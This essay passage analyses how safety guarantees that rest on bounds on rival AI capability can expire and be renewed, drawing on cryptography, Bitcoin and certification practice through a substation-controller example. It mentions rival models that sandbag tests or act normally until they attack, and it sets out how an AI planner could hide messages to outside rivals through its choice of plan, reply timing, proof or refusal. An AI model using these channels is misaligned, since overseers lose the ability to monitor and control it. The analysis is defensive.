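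If such an assumption failed once every four years and there were no delay beyond the one in these incidents, an operator would be relying on a false assumption about 0.6 per cent of the time for a nine-day delay and 5.8 per cent for an 84-day delay. But these two failures began only 23 days apart, so once every four years is probably much too optimistic. With two failures a year and an 84-day delay, the more exact formula puts the figure at almost a third of the time.

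A legal reporting deadline would help less than one might expect, because these deadlines usually start when the company discovers the problem. In the Medicare case, between 10 and 40 of the 84 days came after OpenAI knew, depending on when in August it found out. Even immediate reporting would have left a delay of at least 44 days. Both figures exclude incidents that nobody has noticed yet, so typical delays may be longer.

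### Why monitor a guarantee?

Hatfield-Dodds, who doubts that anyone can write a good enough world model, thinks planning for this kind of monitoring is an excellent idea. But he says it would be entirely pointless for people who believed they had a guarantee.

A safety guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. Mitsch and Platzer say that when the real system doesn't fit the model, "all bets are off". A monitor provides evidence that the system still fits. Platzer describes the guarantee and the monitor together as a single proof. Engineers complete most of it in advance, and measurements during operation supply the steps that connect the model to reality.

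The proof is still needed even when a monitor provides the protection. For the water tank, it shows which readings matter and how much room the controller must leave. Without it, the engineers could not tell whether an extra half litre was trivial or a sign of danger.

The objection is still a fair complaint about the word "guarantee". A utility that tells a town its controller is guaranteed safe, without mentioning the assumptions or who checks them, claims more than it has proved.

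### A rival that gives no sign

Some assumptions are much harder to monitor than others. The level in a water tank can't jump from half full to overflowing between two readings, because water flows at a limited rate. Mitsch and Platzer's method depends on limits like this. Without such limits, the monitor can detect a departure from the model only when it takes a reading, and the fallback becomes a best effort without a proof.

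A rival's skill has no such limit. The rival's developer may not have released the model, or the model may deliberately do badly on tests. The rival could keep sending the controller ordinary requests for load data until the day it attacked, and every observation until then would fit the world model. More frequent checks wouldn't help, because *q*, the chance that a check finds the failure, would be close to zero.

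The engineers can still monitor the port and any other route to the control room, since the rival has to use one of them to attack. Decoy controllers might also attract its first attempts, but a very capable rival could recognise them and might need only one attempt on the real controller. The absence of alarms is therefore weak evidence that the skill assumption still holds, and it gets weaker as the last thorough test gets older. That is a reason to give the guarantee an expiry date that applies even without an alarm.

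## How can a guarantee carry an expiry date and be renewed?

Operators can give a guarantee a fixed term. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it has passed verification again.

An expiry date on the guarantee changes what happens if nobody acts. Without one, the substation's controller keeps running after the inspector retires and the tests stop. When a guarantee expires, the substation switches to manual operation, and the controller can resume control only after somebody produces new evidence.

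The expiry date should take effect automatically, because a busy operator will be tempted to keep the system running for another week. Dalrymple and colleagues list time-limited AI hardware among the simpler devices that engineers could verify in the near term. Such a device needs a clock that rivals can't turn back. If the controller takes the date from its network, a rival that sends it last month's date can keep an expired guarantee in force. A counter inside the controller that can only count upwards prevents this.

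### Choosing the period

A shorter period can make a proof easier, because the verifier has to consider less of the future. A car moving at up to 30 metres per second can be anywhere within 60 metres after two seconds, and anywhere within 300 metres after ten, an area 25 times as large. But some proofs, such as the proof that the controller's code checks signatures correctly, are the same however long the guarantee lasts.

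Rivals also keep improving while engineers produce each renewal. Suppose the engineers measure rivals' capability, spend a time *V* on the renewal, and then use the guarantee for a period *P*. The bound has to hold for a time *V* + *P* after the measurement, so by the lifetime formula the margin must be at least 2^((*V* + *P*)/*d*). The table uses METR's 131-day doubling time for *d*.

| Period of use | Renewal takes 1 week | Renewal takes 1 month | Renewal takes 6 months |
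|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 12 months | 7.2 | 8.1 | 18 |

If a renewal takes six months, starting one every month instead of every three months only reduces the margin needed from 4.3 to 3.1, and the engineers would have six renewals under way at any time. Completing each renewal faster would help more.

Most renewals shouldn't need a new proof. If the engineers have proved that the controller is safe against every rival below the break point, they only need fresh evidence that rivals are still below it. They need a new proof when they change the controller or when rivals get close to the break point. Dalrymple and colleagues expect repeated verification to take less work over time, because engineers can reuse specifications and methods, whereas a thorough set of tests takes about as much work every time. The evidence that rivals are still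 below the break point comes from tests, so renewals will keep taking a lot of work.

### Opponents that grow during the proof

The usual cryptographic bound limits an attacker to *t* operations but specifies no time period. An attacker working at a constant speed will eventually exceed any fixed total. Designers could choose a total large enough for a century, but the system would then have to withstand an unrealistically powerful attacker from its first day.

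In *Modeling Computational Security in Long-Lived Systems* (2008), Canetti, Cheung and colleagues addressed this problem by limiting an attacker's speed instead of its total work. In any interval of length *d*, an attacker can perform a given kind of step at most (rate × *d* + burst) times, where the burst term allows for brief spikes in activity. They guarantee that, at any time, a new attack is unlikely to succeed in the near future, even if earlier attacks succeeded. They don't model attackers whose computers get faster, but suggest that later work could.

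Geihs and Buchmann (2018), in *ELSA*, a design for storing records securely for decades, use a model that includes this growth. They had developed it with Ahto Buldas a year earlier. Their long-lived adversary is a sequence of machines,

*A*₀, *A*₁, *A*₂, …,

with one machine for each time. Machine *A*ₜ must belong to *M*ₜ, the class of machines available at time *t*. These classes can only expand, so *M*ₜ ⊆ *M*ᵤ whenever *t* is earlier than *u*. When the clock moves from *t* to *u*, machine *A*ₜ stops and *A*ᵤ takes over everything it had worked out. The adversary can move the clock forward but not back. By time *t*, all the machines together may have performed at most ρ(*t*) steps.

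For the substation's signatures, the engineers can base ρ on the world's AI chips. If their capacity starts at 2¹⁰⁰ operations a year and grows 2.5-fold a year, the total *t* years after the end of 2025 is

ρ(*t*) = 2¹⁰⁰ × (2.5ᵗ − 1) / ln 2.5.

An attacker's total computation over the years reaches 2¹¹⁸, the signatures' break point, after 13.5 years, in mid-2039. The total matters because an attacker can store intermediate results and continue the next year.

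The classes *M*ₜ are needed because security depends on the type of machine as well as the number of steps it can run. A large quantum computer could break an elliptic-curve key in far fewer than 2¹¹⁸ steps. If one joins *M*ₜ in 2035, the signatures fail that year, however generous ρ was.

The same definition could describe rival AI systems. *M*ₜ would contain the models that might exist at time *t*, and ρ(*t*) would be an upper limit on the number of attempts they had made. But the engineers would still have to decide which models to put in *M*ₜ, because the definition doesn't specify how to choose them.

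### Adding a link before the old one breaks

A series of signature schemes can withstand an adversary that keeps getting stronger, even though no single scheme can. For example, the utility may need to show in 2050 that it wrote a safety report in 2020 and not after an accident. In 2020, it sends the report to a timestamping service, which adds the date and signs both. By 2050, attackers may be able to forge that kind of signature, in which case the timestamp alone would no longer prove when the report was written.

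The utility can prevent this by getting a second timestamp while the first is still sound. In 2030, it sends the report and the old timestamp to a service that uses a stronger signature scheme. Someone who breaks the old scheme in 2040 can forge a timestamp from 2020, but can't get a 2030 timestamp for the forgery from the new service. In 2050, the newer timestamp shows that the older one existed in 2030, when nobody could have forged it, and the older one shows that the report existed in 2020.

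The utility can extend this chain for as long as it likes. *PROPYLA* (Geihs, Karvelas and colleagues, 2017), another storage design, describes how to check such a chain. The newest link must be valid today. Each earlier link must have been valid when the next one was added, but it doesn't have to be valid now. The security proof also works backwards from the newest link, showing at each link that the evidence before it already existed by that link's date.

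Both designs also use commitments, which fix a document's contents without revealing them. Their example schedules renew timestamps every two years, because timestamps depend on a secret signing key that might leak, and commitments every ten years, because they have no secret key. Both schedules start in 2018 with RSA signatures and switch after 2030 to a type that should withstand quantum computers. Geihs, Karvelas and colleagues expected quantum computers to become a serious threat by 2040, so their switch leaves a margin of about ten years.

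The theorem in *ELSA* assigns each scheme a breakage time, after which the adversary receives its secret keys. The adversary's chance of forging a chain is at most the sum of its chances of breaking each scheme before that scheme's breakage time. As a safety margin, *ELSA* computes these chances for an attacker that can take many more steps than the real one. A century of renewals on this schedule uses about 50 signing keys and ten commitment schemes, none of which has to last more than ten years. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing early, the chance of a forgery is at most 60 in a billion.

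### What one missed renewal costs

Suppose the utility forgets to renew the timestamp in 2030 and renews it only in 2041, a year after someone broke the old scheme. The new timestamp is genuine, but it shows only that the report and the old timestamp existed in 2041, by which time anyone could have forged the old one. The utility has lost 21 years of evidence, which later renewals cannot restore.

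A late renewal can also go unnoticed. The person checking the chain relies on the published date when each scheme stopped being secure. If a rival secretly broke the first scheme in 2028, the renewal in 2030 would be too late, but the chain would still pass every check. Renewals therefore have to happen well before anyone expects a break.

Frequent renewals are practical only if they take little time and effort. In *ELSA*, one timestamp covers a whole collection of records. Geihs and Buchmann simulated a century of use and found that, at the end, renewing the timestamps for about 12,000 records took 0.34 seconds. With an older design that timestamped each record separately, it took almost 22 minutes. Substation operators could save effort in a similar way, since one yearly estimate of the world's computing power would serve every controller that uses the same type of key.

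Renewal can't protect secrets because, as Geihs and colleagues explain, an attacker can copy an encrypted file today and keep it until computers are fast enough to decrypt it. Encrypting the original again with a stronger scheme doesn't protect the copy. The substation has the same problem if a rival has copied the controller's software. Even if this year's model finds no way in, next year's can study the same copy. The only remedy is to fix the faults in the real controller before the rival finds them.

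If the substation's guarantee lapses for a month, a late renewal can still protect the town from then on, because the town needs to prevent future blackouts and doesn't need to prove what happened in the past. But the engineers have to inspect the controller first, because a rival may have planted a program during the gap that would still be there under the new guarantee. Timestamping services recover more easily, because replacing the signing key makes a stolen key useless for new timestamps.

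### A bound that adjusts to measurement

The storage designs need someone to forecast when each scheme will fail. Bitcoin, the digital currency, instead adjusts to its participants' computing power as it runs. Its users share a ledger, and computers called miners compete to add blocks of transactions to it. To add a block, a miner must try many random inputs until it finds one whose hash falls below a target. A lower target requires more tries on average.

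Bitcoin's software is designed to produce one block every ten minutes, so 2,016 blocks should take 14 days. After every 2,016 blocks, the software multiplies the mining difficulty by the ratio of 14 days to the time those blocks took. If mining power doubles, the next 2,016 blocks take seven days, the difficulty doubles, and blocks return to one every ten minutes.

*Securing Parallel-chain Protocols under Variable Mining Power* (Wang, Muppirala and colleagues, 2021) reports that Bitcoin's mining power grew by a factor of 10¹⁴ in about a decade. If Bitcoin had kept its original mining difficulty, miners would have produced a block every six picoseconds, far too fast for news of each one to spread, so they would constantly have extended different versions of the ledger. An attacker with about one part in 100 billion of the mining power could then have undermined it. Because Bitcoin adjusts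 the difficulty as mining power changes, an attacker needs nearly half.

Juan Garay, Aggelos Kiayias and Nikos Leonardos proved that Bitcoin's ledger stays secure under this rule if participation doesn't change too fast. Garay, Lu and colleagues, in *A Composability Treatment of Bitcoin's Transaction Ledger with Variable Difficulty*, restate their condition. Time is divided into short rounds, and *n*ᵣ is the number of participants in round *r*, each with the same computing power. The sequence is (γ, *s*)-respecting if, in every set *S* of at most *s* consecutive rounds,

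max *n*ᵣ ≤ γ × min *n*ᵣ.

This condition limits how fast participation can change but not how large it can become. If γ is 2 and *s* covers a month, participation can't triple within a month, but it can grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The proof needs the condition because the software uses the last 2,016 blocks to set the difficulty for the next 2,016. If participation changed too much in between, the difficulty would be badly wrong.

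Wang and colleagues explain that the first proof assumed a participation schedule fixed in advance. Later proofs let an attacker change the schedule in response to events, within the same kind of limit. Garay and colleagues note that the earlier results cover Bitcoin running alone, and they extend the analysis to other protocols running beside it.

The software never changes the difficulty by more than a factor of four at once, because an attacker could falsify the times on a run of blocks. If those blocks seemed to arrive very quickly, the next ones would become extremely difficult. Harder blocks count for more when the software compares versions of the ledger, so a single block found by luck could then outweigh many honest ones. The limit prevents this, but it also slows the response to real changes. If mining power suddenly rose tenfold, the next 2,016 blocks would take 1.4 days, and the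 difficulty would then rise only fourfold. The following 2,016 would take 5.6 days, so the difficulty would not be right until a week after the jump.

### Why the attacker's limit is a share

The proofs also assume that most of the mining power is honest. If *n*ᵣ counts only honest participants and *m*ᵣ counts the attacker's, Wang and colleagues require

*m*ᵣ < (1 − *a*) × *n*ᵣ,

where *a* is the honest side's advantage. If *a* is 0.1, the attacker has fewer than 90 participants for every 100 honest ones, or about 47 per cent of the total.

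Bitcoin's security assumption could survive total mining power growing by a factor of 10¹⁴ in a decade because it limits the attacker's share of that total. A limit on share is unaffected by progress that everyone benefits from. If all miners buy chips that are 100 times as fast, the attacker's share stays the same. A limit on the attacker's amount of computing power would soon have been useless, since an amount that looked enormous at the start would have been trivial after that growth. Growing by a factor of 10¹⁴ in a decade means doubling every 78 days on average, faster than even METR's shortest doubling time for AI task horizons, 89 days.

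But a share can change quickly if one side keeps an improvement to itself. If an attacker with 30 per cent of the machines invents a chip three times as fast as anyone else's, it would have 56 per cent of the mining power. The software would go on adjusting the difficulty correctly, and blocks would still arrive every ten minutes.

### Could a bound on AI skill adjust itself?

The substation's engineers could also replace their fixed limit on skill with a ratio, by assuming that no rival is more than *k* times as capable as the best model they can test. Every month, they would run that model against the replica controller and check that the controller would still be safe against a rival *k* times as capable. When public models improved, the test would get harder without anyone having to forecast the improvement.

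Suppose the best rivals are four months ahead of public models. If capabilities double every 131 days, *k* is about 1.9, and rivals improve by a factor of 1.17 in the month before the next test, so the engineers need a margin of about 2.2. If capabilities double every 89 days, the monthly factor is 1.27 and the engineers need a margin of about 3.3. These margins don't account for any capabilities the tests fail to elicit. The limit on rivals' monthly improvement, 1.17 or 1.27, plays the same role as the (γ, *s*) condition in Bitcoin.

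The weak point is measuring what rivals can do. Bitcoin miners earn money by publishing blocks, and anyone can check a block by computing one hash, so the network can continuously estimate mining power with almost no extra computation. A rival AI system can gain skill without publishing anything, and testing it properly takes weeks. The engineers could offer a prize for breaking into the replica, which would give some rivals a reason to reveal what they can do, but a rival that planned to attack the real substation would probably not claim it.

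Bitcoin's software can't detect blocks that an attacker keeps secret either. The proof covers them by assuming that honest miners have most of the computing power. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that the AI systems engineers can test have most of the skill, or include the most skilled system. If a rival improved itself in secret, like the miner with the faster chip, the monthly tests of public models would all look normal.

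Even with perfect measurement, the engineers have no equivalent of the difficulty setting. The closest thing they have is a limit on how many attempts outsiders can make. If a rival's chance at each of the ten steps rises from 50 to 60 per cent, its chance of completing the chain rises about sixfold, so the engineers would have to allow about a sixth as many attempts. If it rises to 90 per cent, they would have to allow about 1/350 as many, which would make the data service nearly unusable.

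The idea works much better for signatures. Engineers can estimate the world's computing power every year, and adding two bits to an elliptic-curve key doubles the work of the best known general attack. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, keys need fewer than three extra bits a year, which in practice means occasionally moving to the next standard key size.

### Certificates that expire after five years

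Security certification already uses expiry dates. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. According to CCDB's *Certificate Validity* (2021), certificates last five years by default and then move to an archive, after which nobody should treat them as valid. The archiving began in June 2019, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products* page. A manufacturer can keep selling a product after its certificate is archived, so buyers have to check the certificate themselves.

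An evaluation under the Common Criteria includes a capability bound, because evaluators rate how strong an attacker the product can resist, based on the attacker's time, expertise, equipment and access. According to IPA, the Japanese agency that certifies products under the standard, a manufacturer can renew a certificate by having evaluators reassess the product. If it still reaches the level of resistance claimed in the original evaluation, the certificate can run for another five years.

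If the product fails and the manufacturer publishes the report, the certificate keeps its original end date, but buyers can see the lower level the product reached. If the manufacturer doesn't publish it, the certificate is archived immediately. This gives manufacturers a reason to disclose bad results. The substation shouldn't copy this rule, though, because a guarantee about what rivals can do now shouldn't stay in force after a test has contradicted it.

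The American and Canadian governments validate cryptographic products through the FIPS 140 programme, and each validation also normally stays active for five years. The programme set September 2026 as the date for retiring all remaining validations under an older version of the standard, including recent ones. A common end date makes sense when many certificates rely on the same ageing assumption.

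Under PSA Certified's *Certificate Validity*, certificates for chips and devices never expire. PSA Certified expects readers to place less confidence in a certificate as it ages, and advises holders to consider renewing it every year. This avoids implying that a product suddenly becomes unsafe after five years. But it leaves customers to decide how much to discount an older certificate, which is hard because they usually know less about new attacks than the evaluators do.

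Five years is far too long for a bound on AI skill. If a rival's capability doubled every 131 days, it would grow almost 16,000-fold before the certificate expired, or about 1.5 million-fold if it doubled every 89 days.

### A dated guarantee for the substation

The engineers could issue this guarantee on 4 January 2027: "If the assumptions below hold, the probability that a breaker moves without a command from the control room before 15 February 2027 is at most 0.12 per cent." That is roughly six weeks' share of the 1 per cent a year the town will accept.

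| Assumption | Expires | Renewal test | If nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals have performed fewer than 2¹¹⁸ operations and know no better attack on the signatures | 4 January 2032 | Estimate the world's computing power and review new attacks and quantum computers, every January | Staff work the breakers by hand |
| Rivals can reach only the network port | 5 April 2027 | Inspect the cabinet, the wiring and every account with access to the control room | Disconnect outside links, and staff work the breakers by hand |
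| No rival has reached the break point for the chain of attack | 15 February 2027 | Run the best available models against the replica, with retraining where possible | Shut down the data service |

Based on the forecast of computing power alone, the first assumption could run until 2039, but the engineers chose 2032 because someone may find a better attack or build a large quantum computer. If replacing the signature scheme takes two years, they have to start by January 2030. During the changeover, the controller should require both an old and a new signature on each command. If it accepted either one, a rival would need to forge only the weaker one.

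The date for the second assumption limits how long a mistake, such as giving a contractor's AI assistant a login, can go unnoticed. It isn't a forecast, because someone could make that mistake the day after the inspection.

The third date comes from the cautious estimate that a tenfold margin lasts about ten weeks. The tests take four weeks, so the engineers can rely on the result for only six. They started testing on 7 December and will have to start again by 18 January, two weeks after issuing the guarantee. An inconclusive test counts as a failure, since the engineers would have no new evidence.

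If the engineers miss the February date, the controller closes the data service automatically. If the verified signature check is then the only software that reads messages from the network, the guarantee no longer depends on how well rivals can carry out the chain of attack. The engineers can reissue it on the other two assumptions, with an expiry date of 5 April.

These dates are all deadlines. If a new model completes seven of the ten steps on 20 January, the engineers should close the data service that day.

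## Which guarantees still hold after the bound has failed?

Once rivals pass the break point, the operator can't rely on the guarantee for new decisions, but some of what it protected earlier may still be safe. Suppose the substation's controller checks a signed command in March 2027 and opens a breaker. If someone learns to forge that kind of signature in 2040, a forgery can't change what the breaker did in 2027. But if the utility sent an encrypted customer file over the internet that same day, anyone who kept a copy may be able to read it in 2040.

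### How long must the bound hold?

| Property | When the bound must hold | Effect of a break in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers obey only the control room | While the controller accepts commands under that key | None on commands it has already obeyed |
| A report existed in 2020 | Until someone adds a newer timestamp | None if someone renewed the timestamp in time |
| A customer file stays secret | From sending until the secret no longer matters | Anyone with a copy can read the file |
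| A meter that nobody can update obeys only the utility | For the meter's whole life | A rival can disconnect the house until someone replaces the meter |

Collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later requires network access and storage space but no code-breaking ability, according to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026). Three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, have warned that adversaries may already be targeting critical infrastructure this way.

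The last safe day to send a secret is the date when its encryption is expected to fail, minus the number of years it must stay secret. If computing power grows as forecast in the previous section, 256-bit elliptic-curve keys will become breakable in mid-2039. If such a key protects a file that must stay secret for 20 years, the last safe day was in mid-2019. The same type of key is still good enough for the substation's commands.

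Actions that nobody can undo create a similar problem. Suppose the utility installs meters in 2027 that disconnect a house when they receive a signed command, and nobody can change the key they use to check signatures. If the meters stay in use for 20 years, the bound has to hold until 2047, almost eight years past the forecast break. An expiry date on the guarantee doesn't help unless someone is ready to visit every house and replace the meter.

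### Everlasting security

Some protocols stay secure even if every limit on the attacker's computing power disappears after the protocol ends. Unruh calls this everlasting security in *Everlasting Multi-Party Computation*. He wants it because nobody can predict which cryptographic schemes will have failed several decades from now.

*Quantum Key Distribution in the Classical Authenticated Key Exchange Framework* (Mosca, Stebila and Ustaoglu, 2012) defines it formally for protocols in which two parties agree on a secret key. The definition has two attackers. While the protocol runs, attacker *A* can read, block or alter messages, but has limited ordinary computing time, quantum computing time and quantum memory. When the protocol ends, *A* gives everything it has saved to attacker *M*, which is limited only by the laws of quantum mechanics.

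A referee then tosses a fair coin and shows *M* either the real key or a random string of the same length. *M* has to say which it is. The protocol is long-term secure if, for every *A* within the limits and every *M*,

|Pr(*M* is right) − ½| is negligible,

which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*k* as the security parameter *k* (roughly, the key length) grows. The test excludes cases in which the attackers simply got the key from one of the parties.

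Mosca and colleagues prove that BB84, a method of agreeing on a key by sending single photons, meets this definition. The sender encodes each random bit in one of two ways, called bases, and the receiver measures each photon in a randomly chosen basis. They then announce their bases, keep the bits where their bases match, and compare a sample of those bits. An eavesdropper who measured the photons would disturb some of them, so the parties give up if more than 6.1 per cent of the sampled bits differ.

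The parties have to sign these announcements, or an attacker could impersonate each of them to the other. Ordinary digital signatures are enough, even though *M* could forge them. Mosca and colleagues use the limits on *A* only to show that nobody tampered with the announcements during the run. *M* starts work after the conversation is over, when nobody can insert a message into it, so authentication can rely on a bound that fails later.

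Ordinary encryption can't keep a recorded message secret from an attacker who later gains unlimited computing power, because the recording contains enough information to recover the message. If a long English text is encrypted with a 128-bit key, such an attacker can try all 2¹²⁸ keys, and almost certainly only one will produce readable English. Signed Diffie–Hellman, a common non-quantum way to agree on a key, has the same weakness. Unruh notes that without quantum methods, communication can't be everlastingly secure even if everyone has a trusted card for signing messages.

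Everlasting security is different from forward secrecy, which many messaging systems offer. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026) defines forward secrecy as keeping past session keys safe when a long-term key later leaks. It does not protect those session keys from someone who solves the mathematical problem behind them.

Quantum data can avoid the problem of recordings, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. In *Certified Everlasting Functional Encryption* (2022), someone who holds an encrypted quantum message can delete it and prove the deletion. The definition then allows the attacker unlimited computing power. *The Quantum Decoherence Model* (2026) considers attackers who stay bounded during the run and for some time afterwards, and become unbounded only much later.

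*Keyless secrecy against bounded adversaries* (2026) uses a bound that might suit AI rivals better, because it limits only the machine a rival can run during the transmission, not how cleverly the rival plans. In the first phase, the attacker can apply only a quantum circuit of limited size to what the sender transmits. The attacker faces no limit in the second phase. It may do any amount of computation beforehand to choose the circuit, so the guarantee has to hold for every circuit within the size limit.

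### Secrecy and authentication without a computing bound

Some schemes don't need a limit on computing power even while they run. The best known is the one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

Suppose the control room sends a four-letter word and shifts each letter by a secret random amount. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, equally likely keys. Exactly one of them turns the encrypted word into OPEN, and exactly one turns it into SHUT. For every possible message *m* and encrypted word *c*,

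Pr(*c* | *m*) = 26⁻⁴,

so seeing *c* doesn't change the probability of any message. An attacker who tries every key gets a list of all four-letter words and no reason to prefer one.

The proof assumes that the key is random, secret and used only once. The Soviet Union duplicated some pages of its pads during the Second World War, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read some of its messages.

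The pad also doesn't stop anyone from altering a message. A rival that knows the word is OPEN can shift the encrypted letters so that the controller reads SHUT, without learning the key. The substation needs authentication more than secrecy, and there is an equally strong method for that. The control room and the controller share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, for each command. The control room turns the command into a number *m* and sends it with the tag

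*t* = *am* + *b* (mod *p*),

where *p* is a large prime number. A rival that intercepts *m* and *t* still has *p* possible values of *a* to choose from, each with one matching *b*. Each of these pairs gives a different tag for any other command, so the rival's best guess succeeds with probability 1/*p*. More computing power doesn't improve its chances, because it has no way to test a guess except by sending it to the controller.

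A single weaker component can make a system's security depend on limited computing power again. The company Qubitekk used quantum-distributed keys to authenticate control traffic on an electricity grid, and its presentation suggested that no amount of computing power could break the authentication. *A Critical Analysis of Deployed Use Cases for Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) points out that the system created its authentication tags with AES, a standard cipher, so an attacker with enough computing power could still break it. The analysis also concludes that quantum key distribution adds nothing to this system, because the traffic isn't confidential and needs only authentication.

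A guarantee called "unconditional" can still depend on a capability bound. *Cryptography in the Bounded-Quantum-Storage Model* (2007) uses "unconditional security" for schemes that no amount of computing power can break, but the schemes it studies assume a limit on the attacker's quantum memory.

### Proofs that no prover can fake

An interactive proof lets a verifier check some claims made by a much more capable rival. Suppose the rival claims that two glasses contain different colas, though they taste the same to the verifier. In each round, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the glasses, then asks the rival which cola is on the left. If the colas are identical, the rival can only guess, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million, however intelligent it is. The proof is sound against any prover, provided the coin tosses stay secret and the rival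 can't tell the glasses apart in some other way, such as by a scratch on one of them.

Cryptographers call a similar procedure an "argument" if it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Arguments can be much shorter than proofs. Typically, the prover sends a short fingerprint of a long calculation, then reveals whichever parts the verifier asks to see. With enough computing power, a prover could find two calculations with the same fingerprint and choose which one to reveal after seeing the questions. An operator who accepts an argument from a rival therefore needs the rival's computing power to be limited, but only until the verifier accepts.

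Formal proofs don't have this weakness, because a false theorem has no valid proof in a sound logical system. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write both a program and the proof that it is safe, but not the checker. They cite a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath proof language. People can inspect 300 lines carefully, but the software that runs Python and the processor are far more complex, and a mistake in either could make the checker accept an invalid proof.

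### Can physics limit a rival's computing power?

Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* takes at least *k*T ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. An ordinary computer erases at least one bit per guess on average as it counts through possible keys. Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, uses this to calculate the least energy needed to find an *n*-bit key with probability *P* in time *t*. Apart from a tiny amount for setting up the machine, it is

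*E* ≥ 2ⁿ*P* (*k*T ln 2 + *h*/4*t*),

where *h* is Planck's constant. The second term in the brackets is the cost of speed, which is negligible for a slow search.

At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys, at one erasure per key, would take 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules. The Sun will give off about 8 × 10⁴³ joules in the rest of its life, so a rival that captured all of it would have about a 3 in 100 billion chance of finding the key.

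This limit assumes that the rival's computer erases information. *Thermodynamic Analysis of Classical and Quantum Search Algorithms* (2017) explains that a computer built from reversible operations can use less energy per operation than Landauer's limit. Quantum search is also reversible, apart from setting up the machine and reading the answer, and it needs only about 2¹²⁸ steps to search 2²⁵⁶ keys. Riedinger calculates that 65 megawatts would be enough power for a quantum computer to find a 256-bit key in less than a tenth of a second. Nobody knows how to build one that fast, but Landauer's principle doesn't rule it out.

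Riedinger derives a separate energy limit for quantum search. Under that limit, a key needs 667 bits to be as safe from a quantum computer as a 256-bit key is from an ordinary one. His calculation covers only searches that try keys without exploiting any weakness in the cipher. A mathematical shortcut, like the one that broke SIKE, would need far less energy.

Landauer's principle gives the substation's signatures very little protection, because the best general attack on them takes 2¹²⁸ operations, not 2²⁵⁶. At room temperature, with one bit erased per operation, the minimum energy for that attack is about 10¹⁸ joules, roughly what all the data centres in Epoch AI's inventory would use in two years at full power. Real chips use far more energy per operation, but that reflects today's engineering and could change.

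An energy limit is best treated as a capability bound with unusually good evidence. *Key Agreement and Oblivious Transfer from Free-Energy Limitations* (2022) openly treats it as one, presenting schemes that are secure only if the attacker's usable energy is limited.

### Answers that carry one bit

A utility might want a powerful AI system to plan its switching, but worry that the system would hide messages to outside rivals in the plans. If 1,024 plans are equally acceptable, the system's choice among them can carry ten bits of hidden information. Checking that the plan is safe doesn't prevent this, because all 1,024 are safe.

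Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have proposed requiring the system to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or refuse to answer, so however intelligent it is, it conveys at most one bit of its own choosing per question. Over 1,000 questions, that is at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

Engineers can make an answer unique with a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the cheapest plan and, if several cost the same, the first alphabetically. But the system must then prove that no cheaper or earlier plan exists, which may be much harder than proving that one plan is safe. The supporters also suggest a looser version that limits how much information the choice can carry without requiring a unique answer.

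The one-bit limit applies only to the answer. A system that can choose in which of 1,024 seconds to reply can send another ten bits, so the utility has to release every reply at a fixed time. The system can also send information through its choice of proof, since the same theorem can have many, so the checker must forward only the plan and discard the proof. Even one bit may be enough to do harm. If a rival is waiting for a signal to attack, the system can send it by refusing to answer on a particular day.

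### What "provably impossible" leaves out

Even the "unconditional" security of quantum key distribution depends on assumptions. Portmann and Renner (2021), in *Security in quantum cryptography*, list the usual ones: quantum theory correctly and completely describes the equipment, nobody can tamper with the parties' public announcements, and the devices work exactly as specified.

Attackers have repeatedly found quantum key distribution devices that don't work as specified. A source meant to emit single photons sometimes emits two, so an eavesdropper can keep one, wait for the parties to announce their measurement bases, and then measure it correctly. In another attack, the eavesdropper uses bright laser light to control the receiver's detectors and learns the entire key. Designers have countermeasures for both, but Portmann and Renner think the full range of possible imperfections is hard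 to describe, and they call the contest between attackers and designers an arms race. Device-independent schemes don't require the photon sources and detectors to work as specified, but the devices must still not leak information.

New physics could also undermine a proof. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warns that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. In quantum cryptography, for example, photons might carry some undiscovered property that reveals the key. Portmann and Renner reply that no theory can improve on quantum theory's predictions if experimenters can freely choose what to measure. Some key-distribution protocols need only the weaker assumption that signals can't pass between the parties' devices in forbidden ways.

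Tegmark and Omohundro claim that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. They support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of a formal system has a proof. They infer that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it that a sufficiently capable AI may find. But a proof doesn't protect a real machine from whatever the formal description leaves out, as Spectre showed.

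Other supporters of guaranteed safe AI claim less. They intend the approach for systems dangerous enough to help people cause large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This upper limit is a bound on skill, so their guarantee does not cover arbitrarily capable systems. They think the approach suits controlling electricity grids, where the science is well understood, but not building safe chatbots.

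It is a loose bound, and probably safe to assume for today's rivals. But it doesn't help much in predicting when a particular proof will fail, since the attacks on photon detectors and processor caches needed no new physics. A rival only has to find a property of ordinary equipment that the engineers left out of their model.

### Redesigning the substation

The substation's engineers could use these methods to remove two of their three original assumptions.

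| Original assumption | Change | What the engineers still assume |
|---|---|---|
| No rival can forge a signature | Replace signatures with one-time tags | The keys are random and secret, and nobody reuses them |
| No rival completes the chain of attack | Send load data over a one-way link, and verify all the code that handles commands | The hardware works as the model describes |
| Rivals can reach only the network port | None | The same, and nobody copies the stored keys |

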